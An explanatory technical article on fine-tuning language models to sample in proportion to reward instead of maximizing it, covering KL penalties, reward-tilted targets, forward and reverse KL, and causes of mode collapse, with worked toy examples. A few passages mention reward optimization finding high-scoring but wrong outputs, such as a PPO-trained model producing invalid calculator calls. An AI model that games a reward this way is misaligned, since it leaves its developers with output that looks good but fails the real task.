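# Sampling in proportion to reward instead of maximizing it in language model fine-tuning

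## What it means to sample in proportion to reward

Sampling in proportion to reward is a way of fine-tuning a pretrained language model so that it produces each possible answer with a probability proportional to that answer's score. The aim is for several good answers to keep appearing. Reward maximization, the more common method, also starts from a pretrained model and a way of scoring its answers, but it trains the model to get the highest expected score, which the model can do by repeating one top-scoring answer.

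### Answers, probabilities and scores

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer y, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of these steps:

π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · … · π(y_T | y₁, …, y_T−1)

Each factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation omits. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers. These probabilities sum to one, so training that makes one answer more likely must make others less likely.

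Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on narrower material, which changes this distribution. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, which follows human judgements of quality; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning needs only examples, while reinforcement learning needs a score for any answer the model might produce. Two kinds of scorer are common.

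A reward model is a second neural network that learns to predict human preferences. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and training fits a score r to each answer so that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of comparisons between them. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

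A verifier is a program that marks an answer correct (1) or incorrect (0). It may compare a final number with the known solution or run tests on code. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal mathematical proofs, as its verifier.

In a toy example, the prompt is "Name a prime number between 10 and 18", and the model only ever answers 11, 13, 15 or 17. A verifier gives the three correct answers a reward of 1 and gives 15 a reward of 0. Before reward training, the model produces 11, 13 and 15 with probability 0.3 each and 17 with probability 0.1.

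### The usual objective

A model that always answers 11 has an expected reward of 1, which no other behaviour can beat. The same is true of a model that mixes the three primes in any proportion. Expected reward alone gives no reason to prefer the mixture. With a learned reward model there is a second difficulty, since the score is only a proxy for what people want, and hard optimization finds text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

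maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where y is a sample from π.

The reference model π_ref is a copy of the model saved before reward training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current distribution π has moved from it. The temperature β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref, while a smaller one lets it move further to increase reward. The score for a single answer y becomes r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). With β = 0.2, an answer that is three times as likely under π as under π_ref loses 0.2 · ln 3, or about 0.22 points. Some developers set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

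Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are two common algorithms for optimizing this objective. Both sample answers from the model, score them, and subtract a baseline from each score. They then raise the probability of answers that scored above the baseline and lower the probability of the rest. Both also clip each update, so once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow interval around 1, pushing it further out no longer increases the objective. They differ mainly in the baseline. PPO usually trains a separate network, the critic, to predict the expected score, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

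This kind of training is on-policy, which means it learns from samples of the current model (in PPO, of a copy a few updates old). Off-policy training learns from samples from any other source, such as an earlier model, a different model, or a stored dataset. Lambert notes that people who work on preference tuning often use "on-policy" more loosely, to also include answers from the checkpoint where tuning began. The strict sense matters mathematically because averages over the current model's samples and over stored samples are different quantities unless the difference is corrected for.

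### Loss of diversity

In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers even though others are just as good. The model that always answers 11 is an extreme case. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, gave early systematic evidence that reward training causes it. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarize Reddit posts, first by imitation and then with PPO against a reward model, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. After PPO, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning, although a test for logical contradictions between them showed no real difference. The team found no meaningful gap in diversity on instruction following, but suspected that its measures suited short texts better than long ones. Raising β, which should have held the model closer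 to its more varied reference, lowered diversity further.

More recent work finds that much of the diversity loss happens before reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published data and weights, through 15 tasks. One line of models learned to reason from the transcripts of two teacher models. That supervised stage alone removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity of meaning, and the final reinforcement learning stage restored about 4 points. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept a median of 94 percent, even though the algorithm, a GRPO variant, had no KL penalty. The reward stage therefore cannot be the main cause of the loss in this family. Still, the 94 percent somewhat overstates how well reinforcement learning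 preserves diversity. On creative writing, where these models kept nearly all their diversity, they beat the base model in only about half of comparisons, which suggests that training had hardly affected the skill. In another Olmo line, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics, where a verifier rewards one dominant way of solving the problem.

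A prompt with one right answer should get one answer, so low diversity is also not a fault in itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) therefore compares the model with a target. It takes the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, or their expected similarity, and divides the model's value by the target's. A ratio above 1 indicates collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion. On programming problems, with human solutions as the target, four instruction-tuned models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64. Whether a model is diverse enough depends on the distribution it should have, which reward maximization does not specify.

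### Reward as an unnormalized probability

The alternative is to write the distribution down first. Any list of positive numbers becomes a probability distribution when one divides each number by their total. So a developer can treat the score of an answer as an unnormalized probability, a number that is right relative to other answers but lacks the common divisor. For language models the usual choice multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

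p*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The target distribution p*, which training tries to reproduce, is called the reward-tilted distribution. The exponential turns any score, including a negative one, into a positive weight. The factor π_ref keeps the target on text that the reference model might plausibly have written. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reward model's score means little on them. Probability is therefore proportional to the exponentiated reward weighted by π_ref, not to the raw score. The divisor Z is the partition function. The prime-number prompt with β = 0.2 gives a short example.

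| Answer | π_ref | r | π_ref · exp(r/β) | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.30 | 1 | 44.5 | 0.427 |
| 13 | 0.30 | 1 | 44.5 | 0.427 |
| 17 | 0.10 | 1 | 14.8 | 0.142 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, about 104. The wrong answer's probability falls from 30 percent to 0.3 percent, while 11 remains exactly three times as likely as 17, as it was in the reference model. Adding a constant to every reward would multiply the whole column and Z by the same factor. This would leave p* unchanged, so it doesn't matter if the reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

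Z is a sum with one term for every possible answer. Four answers give four terms, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, and each term would require the model to compute a probability and the scorer to judge the text. Z also equals the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's answers, so sampling can estimate it. When the target filters out wrong answers, the corresponding Z is the fraction of reference answers that the verifier accepts, 0.7 in the example. But if the reference model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts, a batch of a hundred samples will nearly always contain no correct answer and give an estimate of zero.

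Knowing Z exactly would not be enough to sample from p*. A language model chooses one token at a time, and choosing the first token according to p* requires the combined target weight of all the answers that begin with each possible token, which is another sum with too many terms to compute. When the reward comes from a verifier, drawing answers from the reference model until one passes gives an exact sample, but this can be slow, taking fewer than two draws on average for the prime-number prompt and ten thousand for the hard problem. Fine-tuning is an attempt to do the computation once, during training, and produce a model that samples from p* directly.

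### Forward and reverse KL

To train a model towards p*, one needs a measure of how far away it still is. KL divergence supplies two, because it is not symmetric:

reverse KL: KL(π‖p*) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/p*(y))

forward KL: KL(p*‖π) = Σ_y p*(y) · log(p*(y)/π(y))

Reverse KL and forward KL are both averages of a log-ratio of probabilities. Reverse KL averages over answers that the model produces, and forward KL averages over answers that the target would produce. Both are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, but they differ in which errors they penalize most.

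The target in the table has two equal peaks, at 11 and 13. Suppose a collapsed model answers 11 in 97 percent of cases and gives each of the other three answers 1 percent, while an even model gives all four answers 25 percent each. Reverse KL ranks the collapsed model as better, at 0.74 against 0.99. The even model scores worse mainly because of the wrong answer, which makes up a quarter of its samples but has almost no probability under the target. Forward KL reverses the ranking, with 1.63 for the collapsed model and 0.37 for the even one. Nearly all of the 1.63 comes from the peak at 13, which the collapsed model rarely samples.

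If a model omits a part of the target that holds a share s of its probability and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, its reverse KL is −ln(1 − s), which is 0.11 when a tenth is missing and 0.69 when half is missing. Its forward KL is infinite in both cases. Conversely, if the target gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, a model that can produce even one of them has an infinite reverse KL, while its forward KL may be small. This is why reverse KL is called mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. The choice between them matters because real training, with limited data and a limited model, stops short of p*, where both would be zero.

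Reverse KL is easier to use because it needs only samples from the current model, and the unknown normalizing constant Z adds just a log Z term, which does not affect the gradient. Maximizing the usual KL-penalized objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to the reward-tilted distribution, an identity that Kruszewski and colleagues take from earlier work. Forward KL requires samples from the target distribution, which are unavailable, so methods that use it have to reweight samples from another distribution.

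Three families of methods train a language model towards an explicit target. Reward-weighted regression collects answers, usually from the reference model, and applies the ordinary supervised loss with more weight on those with higher reward. With a verifier, this means fine-tuning on only the correct answers. Distributional policy gradient samples from the model during training and strengthens each answer according to the ratio of its target probability to its current probability. GFlowNet fine-tuning, which *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) adapted from generative flow networks, minimizes the squared difference between the model's log-probability for an answer and the target's, while also learning an estimate of the target's normalizing constant Z.

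## Choosing the distribution to aim at

Even perfect training reproduces any flaws in the target distribution. The reward-tilted distribution is the usual target, but there are others, which use the reference model and the reward differently. A second toy prompt, with graded rewards, shows the differences. The reference model gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 0. The most likely answer, A, therefore has only a middling reward. Dividing the weights in the second column by their total gives each target.

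| Target | Weight of answer y | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | π_ref(y) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Reward alone | R(y), here equal to r(y) | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Reward-tilted, β = 1 | π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) | 0.287 | 0.468 | 0.234 | 0.011 |
| Reward-tilted, β = 0.25 | π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) | 0.020 | 0.653 | 0.327 | 0.00004 |
| Filtered; verifier accepts B and C | π_ref(y)·v(y) | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
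| Constrained average; C in half of answers | π_ref(y)·exp(λφ(y)) | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.500 | 0.029 |
| Sharpened, T = 0.5 | π_ref(y)^(1/T) | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |

### Reward alone

The simplest target ignores the reference model and sets p*(y) ∝ R(y), where ∝ means "proportional to" and R(y) is any nonnegative score, such as exp(r(y)). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue for this target on prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂ are exp(r(y₁)) to exp(r(y₂)). A model that samples in proportion to exp(r(y)) therefore gives the two answers in the same ratio as people's votes for them. Weighting the target by π_ref breaks this match. If people like B and C equally but the reference model gives B twice as often as C, the weighted model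 does too.

Sampling in proportion to reward alone works with four answers but fails with text, because there are so many possible strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, strings of 20 tokens. Suppose, generously, that 100 tokens would continue the text sensibly at each position. Then 10^40 strings are sensible and the rest are gibberish. If every sensible string has a reward of 1 and every other string a reward of 10^−6, the total reward is 10^40 for the sensible strings and 10^88 for the gibberish. A model that reproduced this target perfectly would write something sensible about once in 10^48 attempts.

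Exponentiating the reward doesn't solve the problem. Gibberish outnumbers sensible text by a factor of 10^54, so sensible text gets as much total probability as gibberish only if it scores about 124β higher, and each additional token raises the required gap by about 6β. If gibberish scores 2 points lower, β must be at most about 0.016. At that temperature, a sensible answer that scores 0.1 points more than another is 500 times as likely, which leaves little diversity among the good answers.

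The factor π_ref solves this because the reference model's probabilities add up to 1 over all strings. If one in a thousand of the reference model's answers is gibberish, and gibberish gets no higher reward than other answers, then at most one in a thousand answers from the tilted target is gibberish, however many gibberish strings exist.

When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B towards exp(r(y)) alone, its perplexity on 12,500 test samples was 2,344, against about 7 with the KL penalty. A perplexity of 2,344 means that a typical token had a probability of 1 in 2,344. The team suspects this happened because there are so many possible meaningless strings. The gap was much smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, 7.15 against 5.48, probably because training starts from a fluent model and may stop well short of its target. Their fix keeps exp(r(y)) as the target for responses that resemble natural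 language and heavily penalizes probability on all others. For Llama-2-7B, this lowered the KL divergence between the model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 with the usual penalty to 1.57. Some improvement was expected because the new objective optimizes nearly that quantity. The fix also needs a rule for what counts as natural language, whereas the usual penalty relies on π_ref for this.

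Reinforcement learning developers often add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and this leads towards the same target. The distribution that maximizes expected reward plus β times the entropy is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which has no reference model in it. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, tested a per-token version of this bonus with PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They argue that the bonus shifts a little probability to a huge number of invalid tokens. If those tokens get a total probability of ε at each step, an answer of T tokens stays valid with probability (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, that is 60 percent at 512 tokens and 0.03 percent at 8,192.

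In these experiments, entropy bonuses did more harm when answers could be longer. On competition mathematics, small bonuses helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus hurt at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the largest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 points at 32 tokens, and from 64 percent to about zero at 512 tokens. Restricting the bonus to tokens that were already likely under the model worked better than either plain PPO or the ordinary bonus.

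It is hard to avoid this problem by tuning the entropy bonus. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a coefficient of 0.005 caused an entropy explosion after 40 training steps, while 0.001 caused none. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, found no constant coefficient that kept working, since a bonus that balanced at step 50 was too weak by step 200 or too strong by step 400. The reference model is needed even for short strings. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) generated molecules as text in SMILES notation, and dropping the reference term made the share of valid molecules collapse even though strings were limited to ten tokens.

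### Tilting the reference model

For any two answers, the reward-tilted distribution fixes the ratio

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Z has cancelled out. B and C have equal rewards, so they keep their 2:1 reference ratio at every β, as 11 and 17 did in the prime-number prompt. When rewards differ, lowering β shifts the odds toward the higher-reward answer. At β = 1, A drops from most likely to second. Above β = 1.96, A would still be the most likely answer because its higher reference probability outweighs its lower reward. At β = 0.25, one point of reward multiplies the odds by e^4, or about 55, and A becomes very unlikely.

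A very large β gives back the reference model. As β approaches zero, only the answers with the highest reward remain, in their reference proportions. How much diversity this limit leaves depends on ties. A verifier produces many, because every correct answer scores 1. A learned reward model almost never gives two texts exactly the same score. If it rated C at 1.9 instead of 2, B would be about three times as likely as C at β = 0.25 and 44,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. In that case the target itself has collapsed, and a model that matches it perfectly will collapse too. (At such temperatures exp(r/β) can also overflow ordinary number formats.)

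With a Bradley–Terry reward and β = 1, the reward multiplies the odds of sampling one answer rather than another by the odds that people prefer it. At β = 0.25, it multiplies them by the fourth power of those preference odds, so a 3-to-1 preference multiplies them by 81. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) shows that in large batches of text sampled from the tilted distribution, the average reward divided by β plus the average log-probability under the reference model is nearly constant. At β = 0.25, a batch whose average reward is one point higher therefore has an average log-probability about 4 lower. The paper also reports this trade-off in openly available models trained on human feedback.

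The exponential is a convention, and some developers choose a function that grows more slowly. *GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write instructions that help another model with a task. It weights each instruction by its reference probability times the number of training examples that the other model then answers correctly, plus a small constant. An instruction that leads to ten correct answers has only about twice the weight of an equally probable one that leads to five. With the count as r and β = 1, the exponential would give it about 148 times the weight. The reference probability is meant to keep the instructions plausible as language and prevent overfitting to the tiny training set. In the molecule experiment, separate exponents on the reference probability and the task score let the developer weaken either one.

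### Keeping only the correct answers

When a verifier v(y) returns 1 or 0, the target can give wrong answers zero probability: p*(y) = π_ref(y)·v(y)/Z. Kruszewski and colleagues use this target for theorem proving and show that the reward-tilted distribution approaches it as β goes to zero. If the verifier accepts B and C, Z is 0.45 and the target is 0.667 for B and 0.333 for C.

Of all distributions that never give a wrong answer, this one is closest to the reference model, in the sense of having the smallest KL(c‖π_ref). The proof is short. Let c be any distribution over correct answers only. On those answers π_ref(y) equals Z·p*(y), so

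KL(c‖π_ref) = Σ_y c(y) · log(c(y)/(Z·p*(y))) = KL(c‖p*) − log Z.

The second term is the same for every c, and the first is zero only when c = p*. In the example, the filtered target has a divergence of −ln 0.45, or 0.80. Splitting answers evenly between B and C gives 0.86, and always answering B gives 1.20. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖c), is infinite for every always-correct distribution because the reference model sometimes answers A or D, so it can't be used to rank them.

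A filtered target keeps every correct solution that the reference model can produce, including the rare ones, and has no β to tune. It also keeps the relative frequencies of those solutions. If 99 percent of the reference model's correct proofs use the same method, so do 99 percent of the target's. The filter treats all correct answers alike, so it doesn't make clumsy proofs less common among them.

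### Setting averages

Some requirements concern the whole collection of outputs. No single story is wrong for having a male hero, but a developer may want half of all stories to mention a woman, and a reward that scores one answer at a time cannot express this. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, state such requirements as averages of features. A feature φ(y) might be 1 if a text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise, and the developer sets its average to 0.5. A second feature, for texts about sport, could have an average of 1, which forces every text to be about sport. Of all distributions with the required averages, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence to the reference model. This choice is unique, and it has the form

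p*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λ_kφ_k(y)),

with zero probability for any text that breaks an absolute requirement. Distributions of this form are called an exponential family.

To find the numbers λ, the method draws a large sample from the reference model, weights each text by exp(λ₁φ₁ + … + λ_kφ_k), and adjusts λ by gradient descent until the weighted averages of the features are close to the required ones. In the four-answer example, suppose the developer wants C in half of all answers. The weight of C must rise from 0.15 to 0.85 to match the combined weight of the other three, so exp(λ) is 5.67 and λ is 1.73. A, B and D keep their proportions to one another. If the developer also rules out A and D, λ falls to ln 2 and the target is an even split between B and C. This split is further from the reference model (0.86) than the plain filter is (0.80). The method then trains a model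 towards such a target with a distributional policy gradient.

This construction also clarifies what β does, because the reward-tilted distribution is an exponential family with one feature, the reward, and λ = 1/β. For a given prompt, it is therefore the closest distribution to the reference model among those with the same average reward. For the four answers, that average is 1.40 in the reference model, 1.69 at β = 1 and 1.98 at β = 0.25. A developer could choose the average first and solve for β. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) objects that the KL-penalized objective defines its target only implicitly, through a hyperparameter β "without a clear meaning". That objection still partly holds when thousands of prompts share one β, because the average then differs from prompt to prompt.

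### Sharpening the model's own probabilities

The target distribution can also be defined without an external reward. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* uses p*(y) ∝ p_LM(y)^(1/T), where p_LM is the pretrained model and T lies between 0 and 1. At T = 1 the target is the original model's distribution, and as T approaches 0 it concentrates on the single most likely text. Intermediate values are useful because a language model spreads much of its probability over many individually unlikely sentences, while likelier sentences tend to be more fluent or accurate. Values above 1 would flatten the distribution and make gibberish more likely.

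Chat services already offer a temperature setting, but it sharpens the distribution over each token separately, which gives a different result from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60 percent of the time and then chooses evenly among ten endings, and otherwise starts with "Yes" and has only one ending. Each "The" answer has a probability of 0.06, and the "Yes" answer has 0.40. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. This raises "Yes" to 82 percent when applied to whole answers, but lowers it to 31 percent when applied token by token, because the first word's probabilities are only 0.6 and 0.4.

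In the four-answer table, sharpening raises A's probability to 0.685, although B and C have higher rewards. Sharpening favors answers to which the model already assigns high probability, so it suits tasks where likelihood is a fair guide to quality. The paper builds other targets from the model's probabilities. To fill in a missing sentence y between a beginning and an ending, it weights each candidate y by the probability the model assigns to the whole text. This is the reward-tilted form at β = 1, with the log-probability of the ending as the reward.

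### Errors that pass into the target

If the reward model underrates a good kind of answer, sampling in proportion to reward reproduces the mistake. Suppose it rates C at 0 instead of 2. C's target probability falls from 0.234 to 0.040 at β = 1, and from 0.327 to 0.00016 at β = 0.25. Such errors can arise even when the reward model is trained correctly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how annotators may each have their own implicit reward, while the usual procedure merges their comparisons into a single score. If 60 percent of annotators prefer one style and 40 percent another, the scores differ by 0.41. For two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, the tilted target then gives the majority's style 84 percent of the probability at β = 0.25, and 98 percent at β = 0.1.

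The scale of the reward causes a second difficulty, because only r/β enters the target. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. Bradley–Terry scores have a fixed unit, but a score made by adding up several criteria has whatever unit its designer picked, and the spread can vary from prompt to prompt. With β = 1, a prompt whose best and worst answers differ by 0.5 points stays close to its reference distribution, while a gap of 10 points multiplies the odds of the best answer over the worst by about 22,000.

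Proportional sampling is often said to be safer than maximization when the reward overrates some answers. In one experiment in *Amortizing intractable inference*, a 6-billion-parameter model was trained to do arithmetic with a calculator. The reward was the probability that the untuned model assigned to the question, working and answer together, and it did a poor job of distinguishing good working from bad. Training with PPO, which maximizes reward, produced high-scoring sequences that weren't valid calculator calls, and the trained model solved 30.6 percent of unseen problems with three numbers. GFlowNet fine-tuning, which samples in proportion to reward, reached 95.2 percent with the same base model. The paper credits this partly to matching the whole distribution. But the comparison does not isolate that cause, because the GFlowNet runs also learned from a store of past samples that began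 with 50 worked demonstrations.

In the four-answer example, if the reward model rates the bad answer D at 4, pure maximization produces only D. Under the tilted target, D's share is 9 percent at β = 4, 37 percent at β = 1 and 99.7 percent at β = 0.25. The reference model's low probability for D limits its share, but a small β overrides this protection. Reward maximization with the same KL penalty has the same optimum, so it is equally vulnerable to reward errors. Improving a bad reward helps more than improving how the model samples from it. Cho and colleagues first weighted instructions by the likelihood of the training answers, found that this hardly predicted test accuracy on most tasks, and switched to counting correct answers.

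Verifiers make mistakes as well. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that solutions in ordinary mathematical prose are hard to check rigorously at scale, which is one reason they work in Lean. On hard problems, even a low error rate can mean that most of the answers left after filtering are wrong. If the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the verifier accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, about 91 percent of the answers that pass are wrong, and the filtered target contains wrong answers in the same proportion.

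## Why reward maximization with a KL penalty aims at the same distribution and can still lose diversity

The reward-tilted distribution p* is the exact optimum of the usual KL-penalized objective, so maximizing reward with this penalty already targets p*. If the model still loses diversity, the cause must be the value of β, how training proceeds, or a limit on what the model can represent.

### The identity

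The proof starts from the definition of p*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · (log p*(y) + log Z − log π_ref(y)).

Substituting this into the penalized score of a single answer makes π_ref cancel:

r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = β · (log Z − log(π(y)/p*(y))).

Averaging both sides over the model's own answers gives the identity:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · (log Z − KL(π‖p*)).

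KL(π‖p*) is zero at π = p* and positive everywhere else, so the penalized reward cannot exceed β log Z, and only p* reaches that value. Since β log Z does not depend on the model, the gradient of the penalized reward is −β times the gradient of KL(π‖p*). Any step that raises the penalized reward therefore lowers the reverse KL to p*.

For the four-answer prompt at β = 0.25, the maximum is 1.805.

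| Model | Average reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Objective | Reverse KL to p* | Forward KL to p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.40 | 0 | 1.400 | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Always B | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.699 | 0.43 | infinite |
| B and C at 2:1 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.800 | 0.02 | infinite |
| Target p* | 1.98 | 0.70 | 1.805 | 0 | 0 |

Always answering B gives a reverse KL of 0.43 nats (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural), which lowers the objective by 0.25 · 0.43, or 0.11. This collapsed model still achieves 74 percent of the possible improvement over the reference model.

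Korbak and colleagues published this proof in 2022. They trace the penalized objective to work on optimal control by Todorov in 2007 and by Kappen and colleagues in 2012. They also note that Ziegler and colleagues, who applied it to language models in 2019, stated the optimum without deriving it. In Bayesian terms, π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and p* is the posterior. The same objective connects GFlowNets with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. In December 2025, Kruszewski and colleagues restated the result for verifiers, with v(y) in place of the reward.

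Collapse is still possible despite the identity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the model cannot collapse because, if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the penalized objective has a unique optimum that does the same. But that probability can be very small, even for a good answer when β is low, and training may never reach the optimum.

### Temperatures near zero

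Many developers set β very low or drop the penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as the temperature approaches zero as a point mass on the single highest-reward answer. That is true when one answer is strictly best, but when several answers tie for the highest reward, they all keep some probability. In this example, B and C remain in a 2:1 ratio.

At β = 0, r/β is undefined, so the identity no longer applies. Every mixture of B and C then has the maximum reward of 2, and the objective doesn't favour the 2:1 mixture over the others. When β is just above zero, the objective favours that mixture only weakly. At β = 0.01, always answering B lowers the objective by only 0.004 compared with the target, while the average of 16 verifier scores has a standard error of about 0.125 when half the answers are correct.

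The outcome then depends on the path training takes. The simplest possible model is a table with one adjustable score per answer, which a softmax (exponentiating and dividing by the total) turns into probabilities. Suppose a verifier accepts B and C, and the model starts at π_ref. Gradient ascent on the success rate ρ changes the score of answer y at a rate of π(y) · (v(y) − ρ). Since B starts out twice as likely as C, its score at first rises twice as fast, and its lead grows. When the model reaches 99 percent accuracy, B is about 19 times as likely as C, even though their rewards are equal and there is no sampling noise. Natural gradient ascent, which corrects for the factor π(y), would keep the ratio at 2:1.

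When rewards differ, even the corrected update concentrates the model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that under idealized learning dynamics, the log of the probability ratio between any two outcomes changes linearly with training time. In the table model with natural gradient ascent, training for time t produces probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)), which is the reward-tilted distribution with β = 1/t. Training without a penalty therefore passes through the tilted targets at ever lower temperatures, and stopping early has the same effect as choosing a β. The paper concludes that the expected-reward objective itself pushes the model toward collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes this. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. With that change, the KL penalty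 only interpolates between reward-proportional sampling and the reference model.

### Answers that go missing

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models (generators used mainly for images), points out that an outcome with zero probability under π adds exactly zero to the reverse KL, and concludes that a model can collapse to one mode without penalty. This conclusion is too strong, because the probability that C loses must go to other answers, which then exceed their target shares. That excess produces the 0.43 nats in the table. The paper also claims that reverse KL lacks the guarantee given by Pinsker's inequality, which says that no outcome's probability can differ from its target by more than √(KL/2). The inequality holds for both forward and reverse KL.

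The main weakness of reverse KL is that it penalizes a model very little for dropping rare answers. At β = 0.25, dropping a correct proof that has 1 percent of the target's probability lowers the objective by 0.0025.

On-policy training also has trouble recovering a lost answer. Suppose that C's probability has fallen to one in a million and B has nearly all the rest. At β = 0.25, C's penalized score is 4.98, far above B's 1.70, so a single sample of C would trigger a strong correction, but the model produces C only once in a million samples on average. Nearly every other sample is B, which scores almost exactly the average, so the model barely changes. Each time an answer becomes ten times rarer, its bonus grows by only a fixed amount, while the model samples it a tenth as often.

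### Models that cannot represent the target

A table can represent any distribution over four answers, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes C more likely on one prompt may also make wrong answers more likely on others. If no setting of the parameters gives p*, minimizing reverse KL and minimizing forward KL can give different models, even with perfect optimization. In the prime-number example, the collapsed model had the lower reverse KL and the even model had the lower forward KL. If those were the only two models available, the choice of divergence would determine whether the final model was diverse.

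Kruszewski and colleagues argue that filtering out wrong answers is a sound target, and that diversity is lost mostly because training approximates this target with reverse KL, by gradient descent, within a restricted family of models. The amount of diversity lost should depend on how restricted the family is. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024), which studies reinforcement learning from stored data, fits the same kind of tilted target using either direction of KL. It suggests that the choice of direction may matter less for highly expressive models, though the two objectives can still perform differently in practice.

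### Noise from the model's own samples

A model can also lose diversity without any reward signal. Suppose it gives B and C 50 percent each, and one noisy update moves it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. On average B still has 50 percent, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Further updates can undo the change or add to it, and over many updates the average entropy declines.

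*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that noise in the updates can lower entropy in iterative self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly samples answers and trains on them as if all were correct. The model's parameters do not drift in any direction on average, yet its expected entropy falls, provided that entropy is concave along each update. The team also tested the common explanation that entropy falls because likely answers are sampled, and so reinforced, more often. They gave every answer a reward of −1, which punishes likely answers most often. The theorem still predicts a decline, in rare but large drops, and the experiment showed such drops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, better baselines reduce the noise, and the team found that they also consistently reduced the loss of entropy. This supports the noise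 explanation but does not measure how much of the loss noise causes.

Falling entropy can also be harmless. The same paper splits a model's entropy on a prompt with success rate ρ into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H(correct answers) + (1 − ρ) · H(wrong answers),

where h(ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ, at most 0.69 nats. In the experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so a model that simply became more accurate lost entropy. In the four-answer example with a verifier that accepts B and C, moving from the reference model to the filtered target lowers entropy from 1.14 to 0.64, although B and C keep their 2:1 ratio. Only a fall in the entropy of correct answers indicates a loss of useful diversity.

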